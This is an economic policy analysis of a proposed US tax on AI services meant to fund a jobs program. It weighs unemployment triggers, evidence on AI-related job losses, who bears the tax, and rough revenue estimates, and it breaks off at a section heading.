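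After 2009, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so under the test against previous years, states were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits while millions of people were still out of work. Congress had to let them compare with an earlier year. Casar's tax would avoid this problem because, as PRIA describes it, the rate depends only on the level of U-4. But the rate would not respond to increases below the threshold, even if U-4 rose from 3.5% to 4.9% and more than two million additional people were out of work.

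The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to reform unemployment insurance, would cover that case. Its national trigger would start extended benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above an earlier low, so a rise from 3.5% to 4.0% would be enough. But this kind of trigger can give false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a very similar rule for detecting recessions, and its threshold was met in summer 2024, but no recession followed.

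That bill also has triggers based on the level of unemployment. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House version, the triggers begin at 5.5% unemployment, and benefits last 26 weeks once unemployment reaches 6.5%, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%. In October 2026, Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill as a safeguard against AI job losses. Benefits under his bill could also last 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

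Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a slower trigger. One of his draft bills would start an automatic government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters, according to an Axios story cited in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Waiting for a second quarter screens out brief spikes, but it would have delayed the response to the April 2020 layoffs until the end of September.

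Unemployment benefits have a large advantage over Casar's plan in a sudden crisis because the payments do not have to wait for the tax. When a state's unemployment fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government, keep paying people and raise employers' taxes later. Many states did this after 2008. If Congress gave the Work Protection Administration a similar right to borrow, the agency could start making grants as soon as U-4 rose and repay the loan from the higher tax.

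## Whether AI is costing American jobs so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with about 25% in the worst year of the Great Depression. The best evidence of harm is for people in their early twenties looking for work in fields such as software and customer service.

### The forecasts

In his May article, Casar wrote that Anthropic's chief executive "predicts Great Depression levels of unemployment in the next five years", but he did not cite a particular statement. Dario Amodei's best-known forecast dates from May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The top of that range would match much of the 1930s, though not the worst years. About 10 million more Americans than now would be unemployed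 at 10%, and about 27 million more at 20%. Amodei said this could happen, which is weaker than predicting it will. His five years run until May 2030, and unemployment is now slightly lower than when he spoke.

Casar also cited Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who has said that within ten years humans won't be needed "for most things". That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how quickly employers would use it or what else people would find to do.

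In late May 2026, around the time Casar's article appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He said AI had affected jobs less than he had expected. Casar suspected that corporate leaders were changing their message because the old one had made them unpopular. He may be right, but AI companies also had a commercial reason to make the alarming forecasts, since employers will pay more for software they believe can replace staff.

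Goldman Sachs has a less dramatic forecast, that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million people at today's level of employment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If the displacement were spread evenly over ten years, it would affect 125,000 people a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million whom US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. Many of the 15 million would find other work, so unemployment would rise by much less than nine percentage points. If the displacement all happened in one year, the result would look more like Amodei's forecast.

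### The November jobs report

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Yet the unemployment rate fell to an unrounded 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, as the economist Guy Berger noted in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

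The two figures come from different surveys, one of employers about how many people they pay and one of households about who is working. A monthly change in the employer survey has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the survey can't distinguish a loss of 6,000 from a small gain.

Hiring is still slow. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Berger emphasizes that the labor force is growing slowly, so the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

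A gloomier explanation is that unemployment looks low because people have stopped looking for work. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by a million over the past year. Berger thinks this drop is a statistical artifact. Each January the Bureau adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, and an experimental series that corrects for this shows the labor force growing by 337,000. The Bureau's count of discouraged workers was similar in October (448,000) and August (441,000), which also gives little support to the gloomier explanation.

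If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, job losses should appear in professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting. That sector had added 269,000 jobs in a year, according to the Bureau's October report. The information sector, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October. AI may have contributed to those losses, but these totals cannot show how much.

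### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of all American layoffs.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job-cut announcements, counted a record 38,579 in May, about 40% of all cuts that month, and 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can dominate one month's count, and companies may also have changed how they explain their cuts, so the totals are a poor measure of AI's ability to replace workers. Over 2026 as a whole, market and economic conditions have overtaken AI as the reason employers give most often.

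A company that hired too many people or lost customers has a motive to blame layoffs on AI, since investors prefer a company that is modernizing to one that is shrinking. Critics call this practice "AI washing". It is hard to detect because a company may cut staff and buy AI at the same time for separate reasons. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 during a large AI push, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to the news aggregator Briefly.

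AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has pointed out that companies are spending the money from the roles they cut on AI, whether or not it replaces those jobs. A company that dismisses 500 recruiters to help pay for a data center can truthfully cite AI as the reason, even though no software has taken over the recruiting.

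The count also leaves out people companies would have hired without AI, and jobs they don't refill when someone retires. The 208,000 figure could therefore greatly overstate how many people AI replaced and still leave out most of AI's effect on hiring.

As of June, Goldman's economists estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Even if every lost job left someone unemployed, it would take more than 75 years at that pace to raise unemployment to the bottom of Amodei's range, though the pace could increase. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and laid-off copywriters are unlikely to get them.

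### The missing young workers

The main study finding losses, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records instead of employers' explanations. The anonymized records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses, and cover between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 through June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, a measure called AI exposure, and divides them into fifths.

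Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs for every 100 in 2022, instead of 110). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew about 10%.

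The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures from jobs exposed to AI fell, so the losses would barely show up in a count of layoffs. But a California study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Establishing that AI caused the gap is harder. Other possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic, and remote work, which may have made it harder to train beginners. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work or for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, and when they left out technology firms. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they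 have since fallen about 17 percentage points below it.

Adjusting for education makes more difference. Exposed jobs employ many more graduates, and when the researchers accounted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. This may be because recent graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It may also be because AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

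The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not show the same decline in the second, a pattern that high interest rates would not obviously produce. Still, the researchers call their results descriptive, and in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen warn against treating any single study as definitive.

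### Why another study found little effect

The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) examined whether AI had changed the mix of occupations across the workforce. The researchers measured the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. For example, if office workers fell from 30% of the workforce to 28%, two in every hundred workers would have to switch back.

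A Yale analysis of the 33 months after ChatGPT's release found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and began before employers widely adopted AI. Workers' exposure to AI had no visible relationship with changes in employment or unemployment. A later update again found no connection, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

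The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and a little over half of those young workers were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal about 1.2% of employment in the sample. A loss that small would barely change the Yale measure, especially if firms kept the same number of programmers but hired fewer beginners. The measure also wouldn't change if a downturn cut every occupation by the same percentage, although the Yale researchers' separate check on unemployment might detect that.

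The data differ too. National household surveys include few workers in their early twenties in any one exposed occupation, so the results for them are noisy. ADP has many more such workers, but its sample has too many large firms and leaves out firms that opened after January 2021. Its data could therefore show a lost job when a graduate joins a startup instead of a bank.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP data with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. Most of the difference between the two sources came from education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs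 for young people grew faster in the Census survey. Part of that may reflect changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Some young people may also have taken office jobs at hospitals and public agencies when banks and software companies stopped hiring them.

Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured each job's exposure to AI by combining what AI could do in that job with what people actually used it for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

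Better records could settle much of this. ADP's data do not identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that stopped hiring. The study that Casar and Foushee proposed in June would be more useful if government auditors could make that comparison.

### Acting early or waiting

Andrew Lautz, director of tax policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that the progressive plans to tax AI make sense if you believe AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web. He said AI has the potential to be that disruptive, but nobody knows yet whether it will be. Alex Muresianu, a senior policy analyst at the center-right Tax Foundation, was more skeptical, saying that the most dire predictions "haven't really materialized". He said Congress should stick to reforms that make sense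 regardless and would also help if AI did transform the economy.

Casar doesn't want to wait, partly for a political reason that applies even while unemployment is low. AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, and he expects them to be richer and more powerful later.

The jobs data so far may not be a good guide to the future. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, found that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg's October article. If they do so again, the data could look calm until a recession and then worsen very quickly. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, so its effects also have plenty of room to grow.

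Casar's plan needs a new tax, a new agency and organizations ready to hire, which would be hard to arrange after the layoffs had begun. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law within weeks of the first pandemic closures, but much of that money went out through tax records and state unemployment offices that already existed.

That is a good reason to set up the program early, but a weaker reason to start the tax immediately. The harm that researchers can measure so far is mostly a shortage of first jobs for young people, which has not brought unemployment near the 5% threshold for higher tax rates. Congress could create the agency now and set the tax at zero until unemployment rises. AI companies would then pay nothing if no crisis came, but the trust fund would be empty at the start of one if it did.

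## Whether the tax would keep people in their jobs

The sponsors expect the tax to save some jobs before the Work Protection Administration makes its first grant. Rep. Greg Casar's office says the tax would help cancel the tax break that a big company gets when it automates a job. That tax break is small compared with a salary, and a 3% tax on AI would offset only part of it, so at the starting rates the tax would probably change very few employers' decisions.

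### The tax break for automation

For most American workers, the employer and the worker each pay 7.65% of wages in payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. Like Casar, Bill Gates objects that employers owe no such tax on the machines that replace workers. In an August 2026 essay, Gates added that a company can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). He proposed taxing robots and AI tokens to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Executives at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates have also called for a token tax, according to the labor-law blog OnLabor.

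Payroll tax is the stronger half of Gates's argument, because employers can write off wages too. The fast write-off favors machines mainly when the company borrows to buy them. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, compare a $500,000 machine, perhaps bought with a ten-year loan, with an employee who earns $500,000 over the same ten years. The company can deduct the machine's whole price in the first year, but it deducts the salary only as it pays it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the machine reduces the company's tax by $105,000 right away, and the salary reduces it by $10,500 a year. At a 5% discount rate, getting the deduction early is worth about $20,000, while the employer's payroll tax on the wages would be $38,250.

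Most employers don't buy the machines that run AI. An insurer that pays for AI by the token deducts each bill when it pays it, as it does with wages. The fast write-off goes to the company that owns the chips, though some of the benefit may reach the insurer as lower prices.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the combined effect of these rules in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* Taxes took an estimated 25.5% to 33.5% of the value of labor. The lower figure includes income tax and both halves of payroll tax, and the higher one also counts public benefits that people lose when they work. The equivalent rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous write-offs explained about half of the decline.

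The last of those figures is probably still close. The full write-off in the 2017 law was temporary, but Congress made it permanent in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) confirms that the 2025 law restored the full write-off for equipment, and finds that new investment in intangible assets, such as research, faces the lowest tax rates, followed by equipment.

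The gap between the rates may overstate how much the tax code encourages automation. Many economists think workers bear most of the employer's payroll tax, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. If they are right, abolishing the tax would eventually raise a $60,000 salary to nearly $64,590, and the worker would cost the employer about as much as before.

### An employer's decision

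Suppose an employer has a worker who earns $60,000. Payroll tax adds $4,590, so the worker costs $64,590 a year, leaving aside health insurance and other benefits. An AI service that can do the same job costs $20,000. If the AI company passes on the whole of a 3% tax, the service costs $600 more:

| Tax rate on AI | Tax | Cost of the AI service | Saved by replacing the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $44,590 |
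| 3% | $600 | $20,600 | $43,990 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $22,000 | $42,590 |
| 23% | $4,600 | $24,600 | $39,990 |
| 223% | $44,600 | $64,600 | –$10 |

The 3% tax offsets 13% of the payroll tax and reduces the employer's saving by little more than 1%. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay the 10% rate on its AI tokens, according to Osmonbekov. At about 23%, the employer would owe as much tax on the AI as on the worker, but would still save almost $40,000 by replacing the worker. The worker would cost less than the AI only at a rate of around 223%.

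A tax can change the employer's decision only if replacing the worker would save less than the tax. That could happen if the AI made so many mistakes that the employer had to pay someone to check its work. If the checking cost $44,200 a year, the total would be $64,200, which is $390 less than the worker costs, and a $600 tax would make it cheaper to keep the worker. If the checking cost $40,000, the employer would save $4,590 by replacing the worker, and the tax would make no difference.

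Casar's tax looks better when the AI and the worker cost about the same. If a worker earns $60,000 and the AI service costs $61,000, an employer would keep the worker if neither were taxed. Payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $64,590, so the employer chooses the AI. A 7.65% tax on AI would cancel this effect because the employer would pay the same rate on both. Casar's 3% tax would cancel about two-fifths of it, saving the job if the AI cost between roughly $62,700 and $64,590 before the tax.

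The bill's formulas might eventually raise the rate that high. If the rates rose in proportion to the U-4 unemployment rate, the revenue rate would reach 7.65% when U-4 was about 13%, and 23% when U-4 was about 38%, which is far above unemployment in the worst year of the Great Depression.

Falling prices would also limit how many jobs the tax could save. If the price of doing a job with AI halves every year, AI would become cheaper than the worker about two weeks later with a 3% tax than with no tax, and less than four months later with a 23% tax.

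The tax would also apply to AI that helps people do their jobs. A clinic might spend $20,000 on software that writes up its nurses' notes so that each nurse can see more patients. It would pay the same $600 in tax as the employer who replaced someone. If the higher price deterred the clinic from buying the software, it might hire fewer nurses. Gates wants to avoid slowing purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper.

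Wamhoff and colleagues raise a different problem with taxes on automation in general. A new company that relies on machines from the start has no workers to replace, so it would escape a tax aimed only at job cuts while competing with older companies that had to pay. The bill's open-weight rule is aimed only at job cuts and might have this gap, depending on how the Treasury defines reducing workforce costs. The ordinary tax on AI sales avoids it, because new and old companies would face the same higher prices.

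### Who would bear the cost

In his May article, Casar said that AI providers should pay the tax, not consumers. Congress can decide who sends the money to the Treasury, but AI companies can respond by raising prices. In a simple competitive market, the customers' share of a small tax is:

customers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose a 1% higher price would lead AI companies to supply 4% more and customers to buy 1% less. Customers would then bear four-fifths of the tax, or $480 of the $600 on the $20,000 service, and the AI company would absorb the other $120.

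AI companies would probably absorb more of the tax when chips are scarce, because they can't quickly supply more AI and are already charging what customers will pay. Companies that rent out the same open-weight model at close to cost have little profit to absorb the tax, so they would pass most of it on. Over several years, lower profits might also discourage investors from building data centers, which would raise prices for everyone. A company with a free chatbot could set tighter usage limits or show more advertising. In their paper on token taxes, Irwin and colleagues say researchers still need to model how much of the cost would reach customers.

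Business customers that pay more for AI may raise their own prices, accept lower profits or pay their employees less. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that taxes on AI equipment would fall on workers, because companies would invest less in the tools that make workers productive. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, by the economist Brian Albrecht, makes the same argument and adds that investors can easily move their money elsewhere. This objection applies more strongly to a tax on computing power than to Casar's bill. A company can escape an American tax on data centers by building them in Canada, but it would presumably still owe tax on its sales to American customers.

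Casar wants the tax both to make AI companies pay for the damage and to give employers a reason to keep workers. These goals conflict because the first requires AI companies to absorb the tax and the second requires them to pass it on to employers. If the AI company in the example absorbed all $600, the employer would still pay $20,000 and have no new reason to keep the worker. The Treasury would have money for the jobs program either way.

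### The objection to taxing what businesses buy

Economists have a general objection to taxing the goods and services that businesses use to make other things. It comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax these inputs even if it wants to redistribute a lot of income. It should let businesses produce as much as possible from the country's resources, then redistribute income through other taxes.

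Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims for $100 with AI or $102 with staff, and that these prices reflect what each method costs society. A 3% tax raises the price of using AI to $103, so the insurer uses staff. The country now spends $102 worth of resources on work that could have cost $100, and the Treasury collects nothing, because the insurer has avoided the tax. A tax on insurance policies would have raised money without affecting how the insurer processed its claims, and the government could have given that money to the staff whom AI replaced.

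The tax would also raise the prices of everything that businesses use AI to make. The Tax Policy Center notes that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. It also sees a trade-off between slowing AI and raising money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Casar's starting rates are much better suited to raising money than to slowing AI.

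The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes taxes on technology, thinks the tax targets the wrong problem. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices, so people buy more and businesses eventually need more workers. ITIF would improve training and unemployment insurance instead. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar argument in reply to Gates. Pringle (2026), in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, quotes him as saying that when companies become more productive, "they don't lay off people, they hire more people". Huang, whose company profits from AI spending, did accept that AI would disrupt many jobs. Even if he is right that total employment would grow, the new jobs may not suit the people who need them, for example if the jobs are for electricians in Arizona and the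 people are claims handlers in Ohio.

Gates faced the objection about efficiency when he proposed a robot tax in 2017. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress", and Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, warned that it could reduce hiring where robots and people work together. Gates now accepts that the tax would be somewhat inefficient, but says that critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He thinks AI will make the country rich enough to absorb the inefficiency.

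In the insurance example, that cost is $2 of every $102 spent on staff, and many people would accept it to keep someone employed. But the possible waste grows with the tax rate. At 23%, the insurer might spend almost $123 on staff to do what AI could do for $100.

### When taxing automation can help

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government could set its other taxes at the right levels. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the United States has not done this, and that a tax on automation can therefore do some good.

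Suppose an employer spends $100 on labor for a task, with $25 going to taxes and $75 to a worker who is willing to do the job for that amount. If a machine can do it for $98, the employer saves $2 by buying the machine. But the country has used $98 worth of resources to replace work the worker would have done for $75, and it gains only if the worker finds something else useful to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation" because it displaces people without making the economy much more productive.

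A supermarket's self-checkout machines are a common example of automation. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the example leaves out the other useful work cashiers can do once the machines take over. This objection is fair in a tight labor market, where the supermarket or another employer has other jobs for them, but weaker in the mass unemployment that Casar worries about.

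Acemoglu and colleagues prefer changing the taxes on labor and capital to taxing automation. In their model, the best tax rates are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by about 4%. If Congress left those taxes alone, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, so employers would replace workers only when doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%. That tax would raise employment by 1.14%, or nearly 1.9 million jobs at today's employment level.

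Casar's tax would do much less, since its starting rates are lower and it covers only AI. It is also less precise, because it applies to all AI sales, whatever tasks the AI is used for. The automation tax in the model applies only when machines take over tasks that people are relatively good at. It exempts machines in tasks that companies have already rightly automated, since that automation is good for workers in the model.

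Under the model, the worker in the earlier example would still lose their job, because replacing a $64,590 worker with a $20,000 service cuts costs by 69%, far more than 10.15%. By the model's standard, this would be a good outcome. If AI becomes that cheap, the case for helping the worker rests on redistribution, because saving the job would waste a lot of money.

There is also evidence that tax breaks for machines can create jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato of an earlier fast write-off. The study compared counties whose industries benefited a lot with counties whose industries benefited less. Employment rose 2% more in the first group, although wages did not change. The study covers all kinds of equipment, from delivery trucks to machine tools, much of which needs an operator. AI that does a whole job by itself may have a different effect, but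 the result is a good reason not to assume that a tax on technology saves jobs.

Another exception arises when workers can't easily change occupations. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), studied a model in which older workers are stuck in the routine jobs they trained for, while young people can still choose a different career. They found that the government should tax robots until those older workers retire. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2022), reached a related conclusion without assuming that the government wants to redistribute income. In their model, displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Employers ignore this hardship and automate too quickly, so a tax that slows automation makes the economy work better.

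These models support Casar's view that workers need time to adapt, but they give less support to a permanent tax or one that keeps rising as more people lose their jobs. The best rate may also be low. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, estimates that the ideal tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7%, and that it could fall as automation spreads. Casar's starting rate of 3% is within that range, though the estimate is for industrial robots and his tax is on AI services.

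### If AI could do nearly all work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax if machines can do essentially all economically valuable work. They start from the problem that taxes on wages would then raise little money. If workers earn 60% of national income, a 25% tax on their earnings raises 15% of national income. If their share falls to 10%, the same tax raises 2.5%. About three-quarters of federal revenue now comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali.

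Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxes on what people buy. These raise the same amount whether a person or a machine made the product, and they don't discourage investment. A token tax could work this way, but only if businesses were exempt. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would owe the tax, while an insurer that uses AI to process claims would not. This is almost the reverse of Casar's original plan to charge big corporations more than individuals. Like the similar exemption that Irwin and colleagues propose, exempting businesses would leave employers with as much incentive as before to replace workers.

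The same paper describes an exception, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When it is costly to help people through taxes and benefits, a tax on technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop technology that makes workers more productive instead. Korinek and Lockwood say this could apply to token taxes too. But the approach stops working once human labor has lost most of its value, because there is little point in developing tools for workers who are no longer needed. A tax meant to save jobs therefore makes the most sense early on, while AI can do some work but people are still better at much of it.

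Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most of the economy's capital and reinvest what they produce, so taxes on human consumption would miss most economic activity. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, because taking more today leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the government should take about 4% of the systems' capital each year, a common estimate of how much more people value having something this year than next.

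### Why not tax profits?

In an exchange excerpted on TaxProf Blog, DealBook put the economists' objection to Casar and asked why he wouldn't raise corporate taxes instead. He replied that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. His reply concerns how to fund the jobs program, but it doesn't address the claim that taxing AI makes businesses less efficient.

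When an employer replaces a worker with AI, the existing corporate tax would often raise more than Casar's tax. An employer who replaces the $60,000 worker with the $20,000 AI service saves $44,590. If all of that becomes taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax raises about $9,400, compared with $600 from the AI tax. That would roughly replace the $9,180 in payroll tax that the employer and the worker used to pay, but not the worker's income tax. The corporate tax would raise less if competition forced the employer to cut its prices, or if the company moved its profits to a tax haven.

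Economists like taxes on profits partly because they don't change the employer's decisions. A company that keeps 79% of the savings from replacing a worker still saves money, so it replaces the worker anyway. For the same reason, a corporate tax can't make employers less eager to automate, which is what Casar wants. If Congress only wanted to narrow the tax gap between workers and AI, it could also cut payroll taxes. Reducing the employer's rate by one percentage point would save the employer $600 on a $60,000 worker, as much as the 3% tax adds to the price of the AI. But the cut would apply to nearly every worker in the country, and Social Security or Medicare would lose the money.

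### Slower adoption and China

Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down in the United States and send it elsewhere. He said he would rather have decisions about the technology made in the United States than in China. In his May article, Casar had already called slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because delaying layoffs would give workers more time to adapt. He also said he was not interested in a race with China that left workers in both countries worse off.

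Rounds told Roll Call that he was worried about the development of AI models, while Casar wants employers to adopt them more slowly. A tax on sales would affect development mainly by leaving AI companies with less money. A developer with $40 billion in taxable revenue would lose $1.2 billion a year if it absorbed the whole 3% tax, money it might otherwise have spent on chips or researchers. If it passed the tax on to its customers, it would lose only the sales that the higher prices deterred.

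The bill could help Chinese developers more directly, because the open-weight rule gives employers a reason to switch to open-weight models, and many of the leading ones are Chinese. Congress could fix this by taxing the use of open-weight and private models in the same way, if it found a way to measure what companies run on their own computers.

Rounds and Casar both assume the tax would noticeably slow AI down. If the price of AI were halving every year, a 3% tax would delay an employer's switch to AI by about two weeks, which is too short for China to overtake the United States or for a claims handler to retrain as a nurse. Their disagreement would matter much more if high unemployment caused the bill's formulas to push the rate far above 3%. Congress would then have to weigh a real slowdown in AI against the jobs it might save.

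## How much the tax would raise and how many jobs it would pay for

The tax would probably raise between $3 billion and $6 billion a year at its starting rates and late-2026 AI sales. That would pay for roughly 33,000 to 67,000 jobs in a country with 6.8 million unemployed people. These figures are rough calculations based on AI companies' known sales. Rep. Greg Casar's office gave no revenue or jobs figures in its announcement, and neither Congress's estimators nor any outside group appears to have published an estimate. The Congressional Budget Office usually publishes an estimate only after a committee has approved a bill, and it relies on the Joint Committee on Taxation for estimates of new tax revenue.

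Some rival plans have revenue estimates. Rep. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, projects her tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity would raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. Sen. Mark Warner's proposal to end the fast write-off for AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to the Tax Foundation. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a levy of under 50 cents per million tokens could initially raise around $10 billion a year, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. Cuban's figure is a poor guide to what Casar's tax would raise, because Casar's would take a percentage of the price instead of a fixed sum per token.

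### What AI companies sell

Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. At a 3% tax rate, Anthropic would owe $2.4 billion a year and OpenAI $1.5 billion.

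A run rate overstates what a fast-growing company sells in a calendar year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. If it sells $20 billion in the fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, and a 3% tax would raise $1.6 billion.

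The run rate may be a better guide to 2027, but growth is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company warned investors that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's run rate barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

Other companies' sales are harder to establish. Google sells AI through its cloud, subscription and advertising businesses. Microsoft put its AI business at $13 billion a year in January 2025, but that figure is too old to use. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and smaller companies together sell another $70 billion of AI services a year, the total is about $200 billion, and a 3% tax would raise $6 billion. The $70 billion is a guess, but an error of $30 billion would change the revenue by only $0.9 billion.

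The token measure could raise some additional revenue from free usage. If OpenAI's paid usage is worth the $50 billion that customers pay and its free usage is worth another $50 billion, it would owe 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion instead of $1.5 billion. Google gives away AI answers in its search engine and said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At 50 cents per million, a year of those tokens would be worth $7.8 billion, and the tax would be $156 million.

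### Which sales would count

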